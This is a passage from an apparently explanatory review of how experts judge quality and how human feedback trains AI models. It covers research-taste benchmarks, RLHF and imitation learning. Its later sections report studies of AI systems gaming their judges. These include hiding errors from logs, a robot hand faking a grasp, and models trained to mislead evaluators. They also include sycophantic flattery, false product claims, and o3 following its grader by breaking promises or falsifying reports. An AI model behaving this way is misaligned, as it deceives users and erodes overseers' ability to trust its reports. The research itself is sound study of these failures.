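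The right answer in these experiments was the jury's decision, and the jury had watched the players as well as heard them. The musicians may have responded to the same things that swayed the jury, such as passionate gestures, or the better players may also have moved more expressively. Finalists also play at a similar level, so they are hard to tell apart from six seconds of sound. Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner repeated the experiment in 2018. They got Tsay's result with her clips, but did not get it reliably when they varied the performances and the comparisons. Nobody has shown that sight usually matters more than sound, though it can.

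Having to give reasons can also change a verdict. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked between 1st and 44th. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler think that people asked for reasons mention whatever is easy to put into words, such as how lumpy the jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit.

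The students who gave reasons were arguably entitled to disagree with a magazine. Another experiment avoided this problem by using the judges' own later opinions. Wilson and his colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, and some had to give reasons first. Three weeks later, those who had given reasons were less happy with their posters.

These students were amateurs. Joseph Melcher and Schooler asked people to describe a wine and then recognise it. Describing the wine impaired recognition in people who drank wine regularly but had no training, but not in trained tasters, who had words for what they tasted. Asking for reasons is therefore riskiest with people who can taste more than they can describe.

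### Readers compare human and AI writing

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) gave 1,634 people poems by ten well-known English-language poets, from Chaucer to the present, mixed with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they judged the AI poems to be human work more often than the poems people had written. Another 696 people rated the AI poems higher for overall quality. People gave poems lower ratings when told that AI had written them.

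Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the imitations easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for the incoherence of a machine. Most of the readers seldom read poetry. Hume would say they lacked practice in reading and comparing poems, so their preference would not count against the poets. Someone who rejects Hume's account could say that these readers simply like clear poems and were wrong only about who wrote them.

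Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) compared the judgments of experts and lay readers. Three AI models and writers with graduate training in fiction wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight expert readers and 131 lay readers then chose between paired passages without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the lay readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages, by a wide margin for style and a smaller one for quality.

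The extra training had mostly removed clichés and other habits typical of AI prose. So the experts noticed something in the first set of passages that many lay readers missed, much as surgeons noticed faults in difficult operations that a crowd did not. The reversal leaves it unclear whether they disliked the clichés as bad writing or recognised a machine and marked it down. Either way, the experts' own training did not make them favour human writers once most of those habits were gone. Passages of 450 words also can't show whether an author can keep a whole novel coherent.

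### When to trust an intuition

Good taste is mostly a matter of quick impressions, and psychologists have studied when such impressions are reliable. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, wrote a paper with Gary Klein, who had studied the skilled intuition of fire commanders and nurses. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is reliable under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough that visible signs predict what will happen, and the person must have learned those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A person's confidence is not evidence that either condition holds.

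Chess meets both conditions, since a position contains everything a player needs to know and a player who makes a bad move soon loses a piece. Picking shares meets neither very well. A person may have sound intuitions about one part of his job and poor ones about another. A comedian learns within a second whether a joke has worked, but a wine judge gets plenty of practice and hardly any feedback, because nobody can tell him that a gold medal he awarded was a mistake.

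Researchers get quick feedback on some decisions and slow feedback on others. A scientist who trains small AI models overnight learns by morning whether a change helped, and can repeat this hundreds of times a year. A scientist deciding which problem to work on may wait two years for the result. He makes only a few of these choices in a decade, and never learns how the projects he turned down would have gone. The field also changes, so what he learned from a success in 2020 may mislead him in 2026. If Kahneman and Klein are right, researchers should be better at choosing the next experiment than at choosing a problem or ranking other people's proposals.

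### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has twice tested how consistently scientists judge one another's work. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. In 2021 the conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

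Agreement on 77% of papers sounds respectable, but two committees that decided by lot would also agree often, because both would reject most papers. If each accepts a share *a* of the papers at random, both accept a given paper with probability *a*², and both reject it with probability (1 − *a*)². So:

chance agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Each committee in 2021 accepted about 23% of the papers, so committees drawing lots would have agreed on about 65% of them (0.23² + 0.77²). The real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from that level to 100%. With an acceptance rate of 5%, committees drawing lots would agree on more than 90% of papers, so agreement on a very selective prize or journal can be high even if the judges can't tell good work from bad.

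The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. The first committee had accepted about half of these, or 11.5% of all papers, and they made up half of its acceptances. If the conference had repeated its review with new people, about half of the programme would have changed.

Low agreement alone doesn't show that the committees chose badly, because there might be many good papers and too few places. Seven years after their experiment, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with later citations. They found no correlation among the papers that the 2014 conference had accepted. Among the rejected papers, which they traced to wherever they eventually appeared, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising the best ones. Citations partly measure fashion, but Hodgson's wine judges had the same weakness.

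### Which idea will work?

Conference reviewers see finished work, but Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) asked whether experts can judge ideas before seeing any results. They collected pairs of ideas from AI papers, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety training, and used published experiments to determine which idea in each pair had performed better. For ideas about language processing, 25 experts picked the better one 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

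Wen and colleagues trained an AI model on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for looking up earlier papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same questions and 77% of a larger set. OpenAI's o3, which lacked this training, did no better than guessing, even with the same tool. These results fit the two conditions well. The trained model's success means that the ideas contain signs of which will work, so the surroundings are regular enough. Its 6,000 training pairs also came with answers, which is more feedback of this kind than any researcher gets in a lifetime. The experts probably lacked feedback more than ability. The ideas they compared were also hard to tell apart, because researchers rarely publish their hopeless ones.

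Experts' ratings of an idea can also change once somebody tries it out. Chenglei Si and colleagues had more than 100 language researchers write or rate ideas, and the raters found an AI model's ideas more novel than the human ones. In a 2025 follow-up, they recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both groups, assigned at random. Each spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, which erased the AI's lead and left the human ideas slightly ahead on several measures.

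The final scores were still opinions, but the people who gave them could see what had happened. The first raters had only the proposals to go on, as people who decide on research grants usually do, and they had apparently given credit for ideas that read well. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the result is a poor guide to the ideas AI produces now, but it is more useful as evidence of how people judge proposals.

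### Safety researchers compare proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) applies something like Hume's method to AI safety research. Much of this field concerns the risks of future systems, so nobody can yet measure who is right. *TASTE* therefore uses human judgment as ground truth and looks for cases where people agree.

An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. According to Baig and colleagues' timetable, the researchers had about six minutes to assess each proposal and four to discuss it.

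Working alone, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only the preferences that a researcher was strongly confident about after discussion, and agreement rose to 68%. For the final test, they also required a gap of at least two points between the two scores and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

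Most of the improvement came from excluding cases. The confidence filter alone removed about four-fifths of the comparisons, while discussion without the filter left agreement at 49%. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but each figure is based on fewer than 80 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A researcher's strong conviction does predict what colleagues will think, which is useful. But the 77% figure describes cases where one researcher saw a wide difference. A manager who asked a second researcher about two randomly chosen proposals would learn very little.

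Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time or more reading would fix these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that experiments could eventually settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. A further 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. No experiment would settle those differences, which resemble the preference of Hume's young man for Ovid.

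The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most other models did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of how well AI carries out tasks on its own.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised their scores on those pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%. The comparison with people was also uneven, because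 the researchers had talked to a colleague before finalizing their scores and the models had not.

### Scoring research taste by results

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured a different part of research taste, the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The contestant, either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI model, the same for every contestant, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports what happened. The contestant then plans the next experiment, and all the experiments together can use at most 40 hours on a single chip. The score depends on how well the final product performs on data the contestant has never seen.

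One study defines taste as saving computing time. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's taste. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

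AI models were thus catching up with experts, or overtaking them, at choosing experiments, although most of the models that Baig and colleagues tested could not predict safety researchers' preferences. Kahneman and Klein's conditions probably explain part of this, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed their problems to have fast, reliable scoring, and a contestant who tries a bad idea finds out within hours. They also ran four of the problems without giving the models scores, so the models had to guess how they would be marked. The two models they tried were about half as efficient in this version, though with four problems the drop could be chance.

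Good taste on these problems did not require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Many used a standard recipe with adjusted settings, and others combined known methods or changed one of them. Of the human submissions, 72% combined known methods. Neither group's submissions contained a new invention. People were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, seldom repeated an experiment to check the result.

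### Agreement or results as the standard

When expert opinion is the ground truth, a test can't show that a judge is better than the experts. Suppose the researchers' preferences in *TASTE* are correct 80% of the time. A flawless judge would score 80%, while a judge who copied the researchers' mistakes would score 100%. This is a real danger, since the judges in Strong and colleagues' study of teachers agreed with one another but failed to identify the effective teachers. Baig and colleagues also have a more modest use in mind. A model that predicts what experienced researchers would say could stand in for their feedback, whether or not they are right.

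Choosing cases on which experts agree can also leave a test too easy. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, examined their own pilot test, in which three experts compared 250 pairs of works. The preferred work came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program could have matched that score by always choosing the first. After they shuffled the order, all five AI models they tested still got every pair about books, brands and technology right. The experts had also agreed unanimously on those pairs, so the pairs could not distinguish a judge with fine taste from one with ordinary taste.

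Scoring models against a measured result removes the first problem, since a model can rightly outscore every expert, but there must first be a result to measure. *TastyBench* used how quickly papers gathered citations, which its creators suspected was a poor stand-in for quality. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with research published in the same fields in 2026. The models' proposals matched the fields' broad directions but not their specific approaches. A proposal that everyone else overlooked would score badly on this test even if it was the best idea of the year.

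| Test | What counts as right | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | A confident researcher's preference | Agreement with experienced researchers where one sees a clear difference |
| Wen and colleagues | The idea with better published results | Ability to predict experiments from a description |
| *IdeaTaste* | What the field went on to publish | Ability to guess what other researchers will do |
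| Jaffe and Sherburn | The measured quality of the final product | Ability to choose experiments when feedback is quick |

None of these tests is a good measure of whether someone can pick a problem worth solving, which is what many scientists mean by taste. A small experiment by Kirgis and colleagues came closer. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), they gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, partly because they misjudged what would be worth publishing. The experiment covered only two papers, and although the markers knew the subject, they were also rivals who had already chosen their own approach.

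AI already does well where a clear measure exists, even in safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that AI's methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. But someone still has to choose the measure, and in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes handing measurable problems to AI so that people have more time to decide which numbers are worth improving. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, people have the least reason to trust their intuition in this part of research, because they may wait years to learn whether they chose the right number.

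## Teaching a machine by judging its work or by showing it how

People can teach a machine a task even when nobody can write down a measure of success. They can demonstrate the task, which requires someone who can perform it, or compare the machine's attempts, which requires someone who can judge them.

### Copying a person

A demonstration records a situation and what a person did in it. For a car, this might be a camera image and the angle of the steering wheel. For a chatbot, it is a question and an answer that somebody wrote. Training takes three steps:

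1. People do the task many times while a computer records each situation and their response.
2. A neural network, which is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, predicts the person's response to each recorded situation. The training software adjusts the numbers to make the person's actual response more probable.
3. In new situations, the network produces the response that it predicts a person would give.

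People can pass on tacit skill by demonstrating it, because nobody has to explain or judge anything. They also pass on their bad habits, because the network learns to copy whatever they do.

### Choosing the better attempt

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a way to train a machine on comparisons with little human time. Three processes run side by side:

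1. The machine attempts the task. A reward model, which is a second neural network, scores what it does, and the machine learns by trial and error to get higher scores. This kind of learning is called reinforcement learning.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that he can't compare them.
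3. The software adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the person's choices so far.

If the reward model gives attempts i and j the scores r_i and r_j, it predicts the person's choice with this formula:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

Here exp(r) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

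Suppose i trails j by one point, so the formula gives i a 27% chance of being picked, but the person picks it. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice, which here is 1.31. If i had led by one point, the penalty would have been only 0.31. The software adjusts the scores to keep the total penalty over all the comparisons low, so this comparison pushes i's score up and j's down.

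Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because people's comparisons were more consistent.

### The backflip

The best-known result of that work is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg. No trainer could demonstrate this, because people don't have such a body and can't work out the force each joint needs from moment to moment. Describing a backflip in a formula is also awkward, but anyone can recognise one.

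Hopper began by moving at random. Every so often, a trainer saw two clips and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. At first the trainer might only be picking the fall that tipped further backwards, but this was enough to make the next attempts slightly better. The software ran several copies of the reward model and mainly showed the trainer pairs on which they disagreed.

The robot needed about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Meanwhile it practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). It learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but the robot trained with that formula did a clumsier backflip.

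The researchers made the comparisons themselves and had no score for backflips, so this result rests on their opinion of the videos. They had better evidence from eight simulated robot tasks with known scores. Most of the judges for those tasks were contractors who had read only one or two sentences about the task. Robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true scores.

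Results in video games were more mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, the machine did better with human judges than with the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A backflip takes only a second or two, so the judge could see all of it in one clip.

### From summaries to chatbots

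In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language. They trained models to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then paid people to make about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to the choices and trained the language models against it. People preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from demonstrations.

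Reddit users often write their summaries quickly, so beating them is not a great achievement, but the result shows that a machine trained on comparisons can outdo the people it first copied. When the team trained much harder against the reward model, the scores it gave the summaries kept rising, but people's opinion of them first rose and then fell.

OpenAI extended the method to general instructions in 2022, and it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the classic sequence, described in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the developer trains a model on demonstrations, fits a reward model to comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the first model's answers get from the reward model. Some developers now skip the reward model and directly make the preferred answers more probable, a method called direct preference optimisation.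 Others have an AI model make the comparisons.

Comparisons no longer drive most progress at the leading companies. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) attributes recent gains mainly to reinforcement learning on problems with an easy and reliable check, such as code with tests or mathematics with known answers. For other work, such as giving advice, developers still rely on human preferences or AI judges.

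### When showing works better

People can teach a machine to do a backflip only by judging its attempts. Driving is closer to the opposite case, because people can demonstrate it but may misjudge it. A judge comparing two clips of a car nearing a junction may prefer the smoother one, even though the driver in the other clip slowed down because a child might have been standing behind a parked van. If he did this by habit, he might not mention the precaution and the judge might not notice it, but a recording of his driving would still include it.

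Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network to steer a van by copying a human driver. In June 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported on models trained on 500,000 hours of driving. Those trained with more computing power predicted road users' movements more accurately and drove better in simulation.

A network that learns by copying a good driver hardly ever sees how to get back to the middle of the lane, because the driver stays there, much as the best players of the sugar-factory game rarely saw a bad output. Suppose that a network has a 0.1% chance of leaving the normal path at each step and never finds its way back. Over 1,000 steps, it will spend an average of about 370 off course, compared with one if it always recovered at once. Pomerleau had already met this problem, and he dealt with it by shifting the camera images sideways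 by computer and working out the steering that would bring the van back.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that when a machine learns by copying a person, its total error can grow with the square of the task's length. The next year, they and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy. The machine does the task, a person says what he would have done in the situations it gets into, and the machine trains on those answers too. Under certain conditions, the error then grows only in proportion to the task's length. But a driver watching a recording may not be able to say how far he would have turned the wheel, even if he could turn it correctly while driving.

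People find it easier to take over the controls. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used this approach in a system it announced in November 2025. Its robots first learned from people who operated the arms remotely, then practised while people stepped in to correct mistakes and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed and roughly halved their failures. People showed the robots how to move and had to judge only the outcome.

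Another Waymo team had earlier used both demonstrations and outcomes to train a model in simulated driving. Copying the recorded demonstrations worked well in ordinary traffic, which they covered thoroughly. Adding simple penalties for collisions and for leaving the road reduced failures in the most difficult situations by more than 38%.

### Guessing the goal behind the behaviour

A machine could avoid copying people's mistakes if it worked out what they were trying to achieve. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described methods for this, called inverse reinforcement learning. The software looks for a goal that would make the observed behaviour sensible, and the machine then pursues that goal in its own way.

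Goals are hard to infer from behaviour because many goals fit the same behaviour. Someone who loses at chess to a child may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to tell which goal a person has. The software also needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals, and a wrong assumption can lead to the wrong goal.

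Comparisons have the same problem, because choosing between two clips is also behaviour. The formula for preferences assumes that people choose the clip they value more, and that they make fewer mistakes as the difference in value grows. If a judge consistently misreads the clips, the reward model will treat his misreadings as preferences.

### What an imperfect judge can teach

The simplest way to use a judge is to have the machine make N attempts and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that true quality and the judge's scores are both normally distributed, and that their correlation is ρ. The attempt the judge picks is then better than an average attempt by this amount:

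expected gain = ρ × (expected maximum of N draws)

The gain is in standard deviations of quality, and the draws come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reddy and Karmakar prove the formula by splitting quality into two parts:

quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

The noise is independent of the score, so it still averages zero when we pick the highest score, leaving ρ times that score.

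| Attempts | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain when ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

A mediocre judge is therefore well worth having, but making up for his errors with more attempts is expensive. With ρ = 0.5, it takes about two million attempts to match what a perfect judge gets from 100. (The common approximation √(2 ln N) for the expected maximum is accurate only for enormous N. For 100 attempts it gives 3.03.)

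The formula also implies that choosing from more attempts never makes the result worse, as long as ρ is above zero. This can fail when the scores are not normally distributed. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is worthless but looks so impressive that the judge gives it top marks. Such attempts barely affect the correlation, but the chance that the judge picks one rises from 1% among ten attempts to about 10% among 100 and 63% among 1,000.

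Reddy and Karmakar saw something similar in a small programming puzzle. They selected programs either by running them or by using a crude statistical judge that scored them only on which instructions they contained. The average program got 8% of the answers right. Out of 2,048 programs, the one picked by running them got 83% right, while the crude judge's pick got 10%, which was worse than its pick from 512. In a larger version of the puzzle, the crude judge's results levelled off but did not fall.

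The formula can also be too pessimistic. Some AI judges in the tests gave scores that correlated only about 0.12 with whether programs worked, yet achieved 74% of a perfect judge's result when choosing among 32 programs. Although these judges ranked the other programs poorly, they were good at recognising the best ones, which is all that selection requires.

Judges' random errors do less harm than errors they share. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared texts and failed to notice 91% of the times the experimenter secretly swapped their choice. Reward models tolerated corrupted choices surprisingly well. Between a sixth and a third of the choices had to be corrupted to halve the strength of the training signal. But the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it would not have noticed the damage.

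Unlike selection, training changes the attempts themselves. If the judge mistakenly gives a flawed attempt a high score, the machine learns to produce more attempts with that flaw. This push towards whatever the judge scores highly is called optimisation pressure. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a language model against a fixed reward model, the scores rose while real performance fell by 90%. Regularly correcting the reward model with real results for a tenth of the attempts preserved about six times as much performance.

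### The hand in front of the ball

The early experiments produced two such failures. One occurred in the video game Pong, when the researchers stopped asking for comparisons early in training. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that the machine learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to score. The reward model had given high scores to situations that nobody had been asked to judge. A person would have seen at once that this was wrong, so the remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons as training continued.

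In the other case, trainers used video to judge a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it had taken hold. Asking the trainers more questions would not have helped, because their choices were sincere and consistent but rewarded the wrong behavior. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

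### Judges who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of such failures. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software, and a judge sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose an open failure is worth −5, a hidden one is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing, and not trying at all is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the program, the judge can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If he thinks the probability of a hidden failure is *p*, he will value this log at −6*p*, which is higher than −5 whenever *p* is below 5/6. So even a judge who is 80% sure that the assistant hid a failure will rate this log above one that reports the failure openly.

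Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the machine gets a better score by making the judge overestimate it more. They also describe overjustification, in which the machine does worse work to stop the judge underestimating it. For example, an assistant with a suspicious judge may fill the log with unwanted details to prove it installed the program. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

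They prove that at least one of these must happen whenever training on a judge's partial view leads to a behaviour that looks better than the best one but is worse. On average, how good a behaviour looks equals how good it is, plus the judge's overestimates, minus his underestimates. So the overestimates must be larger for the learned behaviour than for the best one, or the underestimates must be smaller. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge, and that his choices follow the preference formula, applied to what he believes happened.

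If the trainers know what the judge believed, they can correct for it. When someone praises the robot hand because he thinks it has grasped the ball, the software can treat this as praise for grasping rather than for what the hand actually did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically and also applies it to judges who see everything but don't understand it, such as someone who reads a whole proof and can't tell whether it is correct.

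So far, the correction has worked only in very simple examples. Lang and colleagues tried it on four simulated cases in which they knew the judge's beliefs exactly. Real judges' beliefs are much harder to find out. The correction led to the best behaviour in three cases, though they attributed one of those to luck. In the fourth, the judge's choices fitted several goals, and the software picked a wrong one.

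### Did training teach models to mislead people?

The most cited experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Then 35 people judged whether the answers were correct, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

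After the models were trained, people approved of their work more often, but the models were hardly any more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers or faulty programs.

| Task and source of the scores in training | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
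| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges kept up their effort and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the judges relied on a few tests of their own, which its faulty programs often passed.

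A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The model being trained therefore could not work out the right answer to most of them. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could not check the answers, and training could only make the arguments sound more plausible. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

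Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with general preferences and reran it with a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between score and accuracy disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two versions. When they made the missing text unavailable again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the scores rose, so the original result seems to depend on other details as well.

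The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real judges often can't check long documents. That is reasonable to study, but their paper had presented the set-up as ordinary training. The experiment is poor evidence that RLHF usually makes models misleading, but better evidence about what happens when neither the learner nor the scorer can determine the truth. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human approval can reward models for misleading people.

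### Satisfied customers

Liang and colleagues studied a case where the judge learns the truth later. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant. For the first, a simulated customer compared conversations as soon as they ended. For the second, the simulated customer compared them only after finding out whether the product had the feature he needed. They then had 200 real people shop with one assistant or the other.

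Right after the conversation, the two assistants had almost the same average rating, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once the shoppers learned what they had bought, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. 64% of those who bought something from the first assistant regretted it, compared with 23% for the second. People could judge the advice by its outcome but not by how it sounded, so training on the early ratings had rewarded advice that sounded good even when it turned out badly.

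*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, looks more closely at what the first kind of training changes. When the assistant had no information about a feature, it told customers 20.9% of the time before training, and 84.5% of the time afterwards, that the product had it. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The assistant had mostly stopped reporting the truth, although its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still tell what was true.

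An AI model playing the customer made these training judgments, so they may exaggerate how gullible people are. But a product with real customers went wrong in a similar way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

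The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. According to the passages that Willison (2025) reproduces, OpenAI had made several other changes at the same time and thought they might have caused the problem in combination. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

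*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers had warned that the model seemed slightly "off", but users in trials liked it, and the company went ahead. Each thumbs-up may have accurately recorded that someone enjoyed an answer, but it was a mistake to treat enjoyment as a measure of good advice.

### Siding with the grader

A model in training might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader, the system that scores its output, will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

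Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In another copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If both copies use the style that the grader rewards in their documents, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the leadership's.

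They did not state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model may recognise this as a test and give the answer it expects the testers to want. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, though the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

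Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The balance changed much less in documents where users and the leadership were in conflict and no grader was involved. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The researchers then ran a test about honesty instead of punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The latest version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the opposite. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

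This was a single training run, and the versions of o3 that the public used also had safety training. The graders were mostly automatic, so the result isn't specifically about human judges. But as long as the grader is right, a model that has learned to track its grader will behave well in training and earn the same scores as a model that does what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more varied training tasks may therefore fail to remove the tendency.

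## Help for judges from AI critics, debates and model graders

A person who can't judge a piece of work alone can get help from an AI model. The model might point out flaws for the person to check, argue with another model while the person listens, or grade the work in the person's place. All three depend on the model's judgment, and models judge some kinds of task better than others.

### Do models judge better than they perform?

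The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it recognises correct ones. To measure it, researchers can have a model write two answers to a question and choose the better one, then compare its choice with one of the two picked at random. Half of the time these are the same answer, which counts as a tie, or half a win, so even a perfect judge would score 75%, while one that guessed would score 50%.

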